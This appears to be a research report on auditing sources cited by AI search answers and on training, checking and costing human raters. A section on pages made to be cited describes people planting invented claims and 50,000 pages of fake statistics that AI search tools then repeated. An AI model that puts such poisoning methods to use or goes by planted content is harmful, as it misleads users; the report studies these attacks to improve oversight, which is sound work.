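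The EBU's sourcing score combines unsupported claims, missing links and unsuitable sources, so readers can't tell from it how many of the 31% of answers with sourcing problems a reputation search would have caught.

Gemini accounts for much of that figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to a specific page, so a rater would have had nothing to open. The wording of the questions may have added to these problems. The broadcasters began each question by asking the assistant to use their content where possible, which most people don't do. Gemini often used phrases such as "according to CBC News" while linking to other publishers or to nothing.

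Journalists are well placed to notice when an answer misrepresents their own organisation's reporting. But their employers want more control over how AI companies use their work, so the journalists were not disinterested judges. The numbers also go out of date quickly. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37% in this one.

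### Claims that the cited page doesn't support

The 2023 audit by Liu, Zhang and Liang, the early benchmark for citation support, relied on crowd workers. Since then, Google has put generated answers at the top of its ordinary results, and researchers have mostly switched to AI models that can check tens of thousands of claims.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used a system called SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions. The cited sources didn't fully support 50% to 90% of answers, depending on the model. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively well, but about 30% of its statements lacked support.

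Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describe an earlier version of the method, in which GPT-4 split each answer into statements and compared every statement with every page the answer cited. A statement passed if any of those pages supported it, even if the answer had cited a different page for it. Three doctors checked 284 statement-source pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time.

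That earlier test used different models and questions, but it lists the websites each model cited most. Of the pages that GPT-4 with web search cited, 37% came from the Mayo Clinic, the Cleveland Clinic and two US government health agencies, but around 30% of its statements still had no support. Wu and colleagues didn't rate the sources, so it's unclear whether the unsupported statements tended to have worse ones. Still, a rater who looked up only the publishers would have approved of a large share of these citations.

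#### Three audits of AI Overviews

The startup Oumi did the New York Times analysis that Google disputed, testing AI Overviews on 4,326 short factual questions with known answers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that the overviews were 85% accurate in October 2025 and 91% accurate in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. It also reports that the share of correct answers their sources didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56% over the same period.

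The evidence for that rise is limited. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi's own account, gives the same two percentages for only the 158 questions on which Oumi could compare both versions. Both percentages are shares of all the overviews. Among correct overviews only, the rise would be from about 42% to 60%.

Oumi was able to check 1,609 overviews generated by Gemini 3. Of these, 39% were correct and fully supported, and another 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, so a supporting sentence elsewhere on the page didn't count. Oumi also sells the kind of technology it used to evaluate the overviews.

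Google complained that the benchmark was flawed. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores differ by about three percentage points on a corrected version that Google made itself. This reply doesn't address the complaint that the questions were unlike real searches.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, got closer to real searches by using ones trending in the United States. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 of these searches and collected 7,583 overviews. An AI model, Grok 4.1, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. It found support for 89% of the claims. No cited page mentioned another 7%, and for about 4% a page contradicted the claim or the pages disagreed. Two people rechecked 100 of the verdicts, and their agreed judgement matched Grok's on 98.

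Xu and colleagues couldn't read the social media pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would drop from 11% to about 5%. Their sample is also biased, since about half of the trending searches were about sport.

Support was much worse in the newest audit. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent Google 3,611 questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI published with doctors' marking criteria. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. A fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited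 pages gave that advice.

The classifier used for this estimate was stricter than people and labelled only 47.1% of statements as supported. Agnoli and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on a sample of 100 and adjusted the figure upwards.

The three audits used different questions and different tests of support, so they don't show that overviews got worse during 2026. In Xu and colleagues' data, health had the best support of any topic, at 95%, but this was based on only 74 overviews. Their searches were mostly a few words long, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words and many asked about complicated cases. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page that an overview cited. Nobody has run both tests on the same overviews, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the judging. None of the three audits covered AI Mode,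 Google's conversational version of search.

Agnoli and colleagues found that 9% of overviews had no sources, so a rater would have had nothing to research. The proportion was 18% for questions they classed as high risk and 6% for those classed as low risk, though the gap was smaller among short questions.

### How reliable the sources are

Xu and colleagues measured source quality using Lin and colleagues' combined credibility scores. Sources in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for those on the first page of ordinary results. For health, Agnoli and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion, because they found that overviews used more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while ordinary results included more hospitals and government services.

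Most of this disagreement disappears when the studies make the same comparison. Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with only the top five results. When Xu and colleagues did the same, the overviews lost their advantage and the top five did very slightly better. In the health audit, the ordinary results did better on four of six criteria, but the largest gap was less than a fifth of a standard deviation. So overviews seem to draw on sources about as good as the top results, and better than those further down the page.

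Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, looked at 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care and rated the credibility of the 144 websites that appeared most often. Low-credibility sources, such as social media and shops, made up 17% of the sources in AI Overviews and 35% of those in ordinary results. They didn't test whether the sources supported the answers.

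| Audit | Answers | Claims with support | Quality of the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | News, four assistants | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |
| Wu and colleagues | Medical, GPT-4o with web search | About 70% | Not rated |
| Webb | AI Overviews, short factual questions | 67% | Not rated |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | 89% | About equal to the top five results |
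| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health | 57% | Slightly below the top five results |
| Hu and colleagues | AI Overviews, pregnancy and babies | Not tested | 17% low credibility |

Only two of the six audits measured both source quality and answer quality, and good sources did not guarantee a good answer in either. Xu and colleagues found that source quality and support for claims were largely independent. Agnoli and colleagues compared source quality with the marks Overviews received based on the doctors' criteria. Overviews did slightly better when their sources scored higher on one set of credibility criteria (a correlation of 0.10) and slightly worse when their sources scored higher on the other (-0.05).

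The health audit didn't quite test reputation research, because its credibility criteria were mostly things a program could find on the page, such as dates, references, disclosures and an author's credentials. Checking for these is vertical reading, and a supplement company could meet most of the criteria by adding a doctor's name and a list of references. None of these audits looked up what other people say about each publisher, which might predict accuracy better.

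In the health audit, overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest, and overviews with no sources scored about the same as those that had them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer and then look for pages that agree with it, but they couldn't tell which. If either is right, the reputation of a linked page is little evidence of where the claim came from, although it still matters to a reader who clicks on the link.

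#### Shops

Reputation research should be most useful for shopping, where the danger is often the website itself. In *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, Landymore (2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky websites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These sites included knockoff sellers, sites that impersonated real shops and sites that had taken over the names of defunct shops. The chatbot recommended the risky site as a place to shop in 57% of the answers that included one, and warned the shopper away in only 9%.

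A search for reviews could expose a knockoff seller that had already cheated people. An impersonator is harder to detect, because a search for the brand's name brings up praise for the real company. The rater would need to search for the exact web address, as in two of Google's four sample searches, and even that may find nothing about a new site. Risky recommendations seemed most common for smaller brands, whose genuine websites a rater is least likely to know.

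### Sound sources and missing context

The overviews' errors about health were mostly omissions. On the doctors' criteria, they earned 54% of the available points for accuracy but only 22% for completeness, and Agnoli and colleagues attribute 89% of the lost accuracy points to missing content. The overviews were much better at recognising emergencies, and referred people to care with suitable urgency in 95% of the conversations that called for it.

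The doctors wrote the criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than overviews, so the completeness score is probably a bit too low. GPT-4.1 did the marking and agreed with doctors slightly more than they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the model, but it also shows how much room there is for disagreement.

Errors were easier to find when the judge knew what to look for. The judge passed 93% of the overviews on a general criterion that asked for no factually incorrect information. But for 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific wrong or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made one. One such claim is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Some of the overviews with these errors had passed the general check.

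In the audit of pregnancy and baby care, only 11% of overviews included a safeguard such as advice to see a doctor, but some answers, such as one about when babies start to smile, don't need one. A bigger concern is that when an overview and a featured snippet appeared on the same page, a third of the pairs were inconsistent. In one case they disagreed about whether feta cheese is safe to eat during pregnancy, though each might have cited a respectable website. Feta can carry listeria, which can cause a miscarriage.

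Neither health audit checked whether the missing warning was on the cited page. If it was, the model left it out, and a rater could find the mistake by reading the page. If it wasn't, the source was inadequate for the question. The completeness scores don't show which problem occurred, though the two need different remedies. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the person asking. A study of healthy adults could support a statement about a drug's safety word for word and still be the wrong source for a pregnant woman.

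Knowing who published a source may help little in checking even a simple fact. Google's overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. According to the Miami Herald, the overview linked to a Facebook page belonging to Marley's daughter, a travel blog and Wikipedia. The daughter's post didn't mention the opening date, the blog was vague about it, and Wikipedia gave both years. A rater who researched the three sources would have approved of at least two of them. Finding the error required reading the pages and then looking for a better source, such as the Jamaican newspaper that reported the opening the next day.

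Outside auditors also can't see how often errors like these reach people or what those people do next. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. This lack of access weakens Google's complaint that auditors use unrealistic questions, because Google has the real questions and auditors have to rely on trending searches and benchmarks.

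### Pages made to be cited

Some people now publish pages to test whether AI systems will repeat what they say. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, wrote a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on his victory in a championship he had made up. The Miami Herald reports that a day later, Google put him at the top of its own list and cited the victory.

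Researching the author would have made the blog seem more trustworthy, because Germain is a real journalist at a respected organisation. Searching for the South Dakota International Hot Dog Eating Championship would have worked better, since a real championship would have left some trace beyond his blog. Google replied that its AI features have the same protections that keep most spam out of its results, and that most of these examples involve searches people wouldn't do. The second point is fair for the hot dog example, but Podqi asked ordinary questions about where to buy a brand's products, and Gemini still showed risky shops in a few of its answers.

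Planting a claim doesn't always work. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools already cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers mostly failed with their other topics. An invented concept has an advantage because there are no honest pages about it to compete with. A rater who looked up the host website would learn only that it was a real, popular platform, so they would have to research whoever wrote the post.

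A reputation search can even turn up false support for a source. *Publier de fausses statistiques pour être cité dans les LLM*, an October 2026 French article about publishing fake statistics for AI models to cite, describes one person's seven-month experiment. In March, the experimenter had GPT-4.1 write more than 50,000 pages of invented statistics for about $50 and put them on a website that represented no real organisation. Google soon removed the site from its results, but ChatGPT kept using its numbers. The experimenter reports that more than 330 other domains linked to the site, including Shopify and DHL.

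A rater who searched for that site's address might well have found those links and mistaken them for endorsements by large companies, when the people who added them had probably just needed a statistic. The rater would have had a better chance of judging the site correctly at the first step of Google's procedure, finding out who is responsible for the website. No one was named as responsible for this site, though a publisher of 50,000 pages of business statistics should be identified.

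A website can also be unreliable when a real company is behind it. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026), an investigative reporter at ProPublica, recounts how a registered company's fictional website and Google's unreliable answers nearly convinced him that he had missed something major in a story. A company register would have confirmed that the firm existed, but the phone numbers were more revealing. Those listed online for a multinational oil storage company were also the numbers of a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and an obstetrician's office. Anyone could find this by searching for the numbers, but Google's sample searches for raters cover only a company's name and web address.

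## How raters of generated answers could be trained and checked

A rater of generated answers has to compare the answer with the cited page, find out who published the page, and notice what the answer leaves out. The searches Google writes out for raters would help with the second task and need little change. Google's entry test is less useful because it can't show what raters do in their day-to-day work.

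Researchers have tested several ways of improving raters' work, mostly on tasks such as judging whether a web page is relevant to a search. Nobody appears to have tested these methods on people who research the sources behind AI Overviews, so applying the results to those raters is an inference.

### Planting test cases

Suppose that 5% of the sources cited in AI answers are bad, and a supervisor checks a rater's work on 20 sources chosen at random. The chance that all 20 are good is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A rater who called every source good without searching would therefore get a perfect score in more than a third of these audits. The supervisor would have to check 59 sources to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one.

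Gold items make the audit much more informative. Suppose a rater researches a random half of their sources, catching every bad source in that half and missing the others. They would get through the random audit without a mistake about 60% of the time. If the supervisor planted five bad sources instead, the rater would catch all five only about 3% of the time.

The planted sources, like the jungle gym shop, have to look respectable until somebody searches elsewhere. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, add that gold items should have answers that are certain and should look like ordinary work. In their experiment, 90 people chose the better of two AI responses. Some gold items came from the same data as the ordinary tasks, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common attention check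 in surveys. The items from the same data were better at separating people who did the rest of the work well from those who did it badly.

Their method of finding gold items wouldn't suit reputation research, though. They used an AI model that predicts people's preferences and picked the items on which it was most confident. A model judging websites would probably be most confident about famous hospitals and obvious frauds, which raters can also recognise without searching. Investigators would have to establish each answer themselves. They would also need plenty of items, because raters learn to recognise repeated ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend from a few dozen to a hundred.

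Paying a bonus to raters who pass creates another problem, which the same paper analyses mathematically. Raters who want the bonus can save effort by working just well enough to pass, and it is hard to tell whether someone close to the pass mark is above or below it. Adding gold items would quickly remove most of the luck from the result if raters' effort were fixed, but when they adjust their effort this way, the variance of the result shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of gold items. Going from 25 items to 100 would reduce the variance by a bit more than half.

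A test for raters of generated answers could plant each kind of error in a separate answer. One answer might cite a shop with a well-designed website and a record of fraud. Another might link to a good hospital page that doesn't contain the claim, and a third might omit a warning that the cited page gives. Raters who missed only the first error would need different training from those who missed only the other two.

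An entry test could use the same material. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020) describes a test for people who look for mistakes in computer-written text. Applicants had to find at least 70% of the errors that the researchers already knew were in a text. This is harder to pass by luck than a test that asks for one overall score. The researchers paid about $20 an hour but still received careless work until they also restricted the job to highly rated workers with American bachelor's degrees, so some of the improvement came from choosing different people.

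### Asking raters for their evidence

Requiring a reason can improve a rating even if nobody reads the reason. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, paid workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version of the task, workers only gave a rating. In another, they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported it. Individual workers were right 65% of the time in the first version and 80% in the second. Experienced workers took 27 seconds in the first version and 29 in the second.

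The pasted excerpts also made the ratings easier to check. In another version, reviewers saw the first worker's rating and excerpt and could change the rating. They corrected 82% of the first workers' mistakes and introduced no new ones. The majority view of one worker and four reviewers was right for 96% of pages, compared with 84% for five people who worked separately and gave no excerpts.

This method should work well for checking whether a citation supports a claim. A rater would paste in the sentence on the cited page that supports the claim, and a rater who couldn't find one would have good reason to mark the claim unsupported. A reviewer could then compare the claim with the pasted sentence without reading the whole page.

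For reputation, the passage would have to come from a different website. A sentence from the publisher's own "About us" page would satisfy Kutlu and colleagues' instructions, but it would show only that the rater had read vertically. A better form would ask for an outside page's address, its publisher and the relevant sentence. A rater who found nothing would list the searches they tried. This would fit in the notes grid Google already provides. But it would take longer than two seconds, and the gain in accuracy might be different.

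Missing context is harder to document because there may be no sentence to paste. The rater could name the missing warning and link to a source that gives it, but only if they knew or suspected that something was missing.

### Feedback and practice

Gold items can also teach if raters see the right answer straight after giving theirs. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested this on people who drew boxes around faces in photographs. The researchers also tried paying more for photographs with more faces, giving bonuses, splitting up the task, and having workers improve on each other's boxes. Only the gold items with feedback improved the work. The best version tested people at the start and regularly afterwards, with warnings and bonuses that depended on the results. Its workers were 7.5% more accurate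 than those doing the ordinary task.

People looking for faces in photographs became less accurate and missed more faces as the number in a photograph increased. Raters investigating publishers may have a similar problem, although the two tasks have little in common. They may well take less care over each citation in an answer with eight than in an answer with one, particularly if they earn the same for both.

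Some evidence comes from tasks closer to a rater's job. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study of four kinds of online work, including finding information, in which training improved performance by 5% and cut the time taken by 40%, and another in which examples from experts helped people with complex web searches. They also warn that the choice of examples can bias workers. If every training case about a small website exposed a fraud, raters might learn to distrust small websites.

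Practice seems to help people who check AI-written text. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. People working without help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later round, when people in the same pool had more experience of fact-checking. Some of the less accurate people may have dropped out in between, so practice might not explain the whole improvement.

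Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct, but this bonus had less effect than bonuses did in Panizza and colleagues' experiments. On the sentences where an AI fact-checker's confidence was lowest, accuracy was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. A bonus can make people try harder without teaching them how to find better evidence.

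### What agreement and expert review can show

Employers often measure quality by how often raters agree, but raw agreement looks impressive whenever most sources are good. In an invented example, two raters judge the same 100 websites:

| | Second rater: sound | Second rater: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: sound | 70 | 10 |
| First rater: unsound | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 80 of the 100 websites, but much of that agreement could be chance. Each of them called 80 websites sound and 20 unsound. If they had assigned those verdicts at random, both would have said "sound" for 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the websites and "unsound" for 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so they would have agreed on 68%.

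Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figure is low because both raters objected to only 10 of the 30 websites that at least one of them objected to.

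Kappa also reveals a rater who isn't checking the websites. If the second rater had called all 100 sound without looking, the two would still have agreed on 80, but kappa would be 0.

Kappa depends on how common bad websites are, so an employer shouldn't compare it between very different batches of work. With the same 80% agreement, two raters who each called half the websites unsound would have a kappa of 0.6. Raters can also have a high kappa and still be wrong, though agreement and accuracy improved together in Kutlu and colleagues' experiment. Requiring excerpts raised a version of kappa for larger groups from 0.61 to 0.79.

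When raters disagree, somebody with more time or knowledge has to redo the work to find out who is right. There is less evidence that expert review improves ratings than that gold items or written reasons do. Kutlu and colleagues used expert review to check their answer key, which was several years old. One of them judged 200 of the pages without seeing the official answers, and agreed with those answers 95% of the time on whether a page was relevant. Reviewers could check gold items the same way, because a shop that was honest when somebody wrote the answer may have changed hands.

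A random sample of everyday work would contain few bad sources, so an employer could also send reviewers medical and financial answers, sources that nobody had rated before, and cases where raters disagreed. Reviewers would still need some random cases to find mistakes that nobody had thought to look for.

Experts often disagree too, as Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers did, so raters should see the reviewer's evidence and be able to challenge it. FigureEight, a crowdsourcing company that is now part of Appen, encouraged its clients to write a reason for each gold answer and let workers appeal. With such a system, a careful rater who found a fraud that everyone else had missed could submit the evidence.

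### AI help for people who check facts

AI could do some of the searching for raters. In an early experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people decided whether difficult claims were true. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw a ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
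|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Reading an explanation from ChatGPT took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for the passages. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations did worse than those who had no help. By these figures, explanations lead to more accurate judgements than passages only if the AI is right more than about 70% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. The 70% threshold is only a rough guide because there were just 16 people in each group.

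AI systems have improved a lot since then, so their verdicts are more often worth following. But if a model is reliable on easy claims, an employer has less reason to pay people to check them. People are most useful on the claims the AI gets wrong, where following its verdict does the most harm.

Jain and colleagues tested an AI fact-checker that could search the web. It correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, which was better than people working alone. But on the 280 sentences it was least confident about, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority view of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

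Different groups then got different kinds of help with the hard sentences. One group saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. They were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for people without help. The quotations helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. No other display produced a significant improvement overall. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, even though the display warned them that it could be misleading.

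Combining the AI's confident ratings with those of people who saw the quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But the quotations no longer helped in the later round, which used more experienced raters. In that round, also showing raters the AI's verdict and confidence lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. An employer would therefore have to keep testing whether its AI assistant still helped raters.

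#### Offering several answers

An assistant could also suggest more than one answer to encourage people to compare them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions, and they didn't become significantly better at catching the model's errors.

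Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, got a more worrying result with 416 raters. Their assistant showed three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy barely changed (from 62.5% to 61.7%), but accuracy on questions the AI had answered wrongly fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On one set of factual questions, overall accuracy fell by 26.3 percentage points. An employer that looked only at the overall figure would not have noticed that its raters were correcting far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

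The assistant couldn't search the web, which probably made its suggestions worse on factual questions. Shi and colleagues also describe their comparisons as observational, so they can't be sure that the assistant caused all of the difference. Still, when the AI's top choice was wrong, only 11% of the raters who picked a listed answer picked the right one on one set of questions, and 16% on another, even though the screen didn't show which answer was the AI's top choice.

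#### Showing who published the evidence

People are more likely to read evidence that is already on the screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict and two documents they could open beside it. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies that provided links, only 10% to 28% of people followed them. Explanations made people less thorough. Of those who saw only the verdict and its level of certainty, 83% opened all the documents, compared with just over half of those who also saw an explanation.

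Warren and colleagues hid who had published the documents so that people's opinions of a source wouldn't affect the results. Participants complained that this made the evidence hard to trust. Some tried to guess how reliable it was from the writing style or the presence of statistics, which is a poor method because invented statistics are so easy to generate.

Counting how often people check an answer wouldn't reveal whether they rely on AI too much. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but many still trusted the chatbot more than they should have, and some checked its answers by asking the same chatbot.

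Together, these experiments support using an assistant that runs the reputation searches and shows the rater short passages with their publishers' names, without a verdict. The rater could still open the full pages. Nobody seems to have tested such an assistant on reputation research, and it could mislead raters by showing only praise. A test would have to include websites whose best-known coverage is favourable and whose serious problems appear further down the search results.

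### What eight sources would cost

Properly checking an answer with eight sources would probably take about half an hour. This is a rough estimate, based on three minutes to research each publisher and one minute to check whether the cited page supports the claim. Fact-checkers needed a little over three minutes to find out who was behind minimumwage.com, and Jain and colleagues' participants took an average of 2.4 minutes to check a sentence without help in the first round.

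Researching eight publishers would take 24 minutes and eight support checks another 8, for a total of 32 minutes per answer, or $8 in wages at the $15 an hour that Appen's raters earned. Raters of Google's AI answers have had only three or ten minutes for some tasks, so employers can't expect them to check every source in that time.

Researching only some of the sources or storing what raters find could save money. The table compares the cost of reputation research for 1,000 answers with eight citations each. It assumes that each website appears four times on average.

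| Approach | Publishers to research | Time | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research every citation | 8,000 | 400 hours | $6,000 |
| Research two random citations per answer | 2,000 | 100 hours | $1,500 |
| Research each website once and store the verdict | 2,000 | 100 hours | $1,500 |

Researching every citation wastes time because raters would investigate the same well-known hospitals repeatedly. A random sample is enough if the employer only wants to know how common bad sources are. In a sample of 2,000 citations, an estimate of 5% would be accurate to within about one percentage point, provided bad sources weren't concentrated in a few answers. But if one of an answer's eight sources was bad, a rater who checked two at random would miss it three times out of four.

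Stored verdicts on websites cover every citation at the same cost as checking the sample, and they save more as the same websites come up more often. They would be most useful for health answers, since a few large organisations supplied many of the citations in Wu and colleagues' tests. They would save less on shopping or local questions, where answers cite a wider range of obscure websites.

A website's reputation can differ by topic and by creator, so a single score wouldn't be enough. Each record could include the topic, the creator, the date and the evidence, so later raters could see what the verdict was based on. Raters would have to recheck each website's reputation after a change of ownership or a set period. A mistake in a stored verdict would affect every answer that cited the website, so expert reviewers should probably check the most frequently used verdicts first.

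None of this saves time on checking citation support, because each claim is new even if the website is familiar. The 8,000 support checks would add about 133 hours and $2,000 to every row of the table. AI models can do much of this work, as they did in the audits. Raters could then focus on the cases where a model's result was uncertain, plus a sample of the rest.

### The case against relying on reputation

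One could argue that raters should spend almost none of this time on reputation. The audits showed that a page from an excellent publisher may not support the claim it is cited for. Raters would often learn more about the answer by reading the cited page for three minutes than by researching its publisher for as long, and this wouldn't favour large, famous organisations over small ones.

It makes sense for raters to check first whether the cited page contains the claim. If it doesn't, the citation has already failed, and they needn't research who published the page. At the rate of support that Agnoli and colleagues estimated for health overviews, checking in this order would avoid more than 40% of the reputation research.

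Checking that a page supports an answer isn't enough, because a dishonest shop's page can fully support an answer that repeats its promises. Reading the page more carefully wouldn't help much, because its owner wrote it to be convincing. The rater could sometimes check the claim elsewhere, but whether a shop delivers what it promises is largely a question about its reputation.

Whether the research is worth its cost depends mainly on how often a supported claim comes from a bad source and how much harm the claim could do. If 1 in 20 such sources were bad, raters would find one per hour of research, at a cost of $15. If 1 in 1,000 were bad, finding one would take 50 hours and cost $750. Risky websites were common enough in Podqi's shopping test that the research seems to cost little compared with what a cheated customer might lose. Spending $750 to find one unreliable travel blog among the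 sources for a museum's opening date would be hard to justify.
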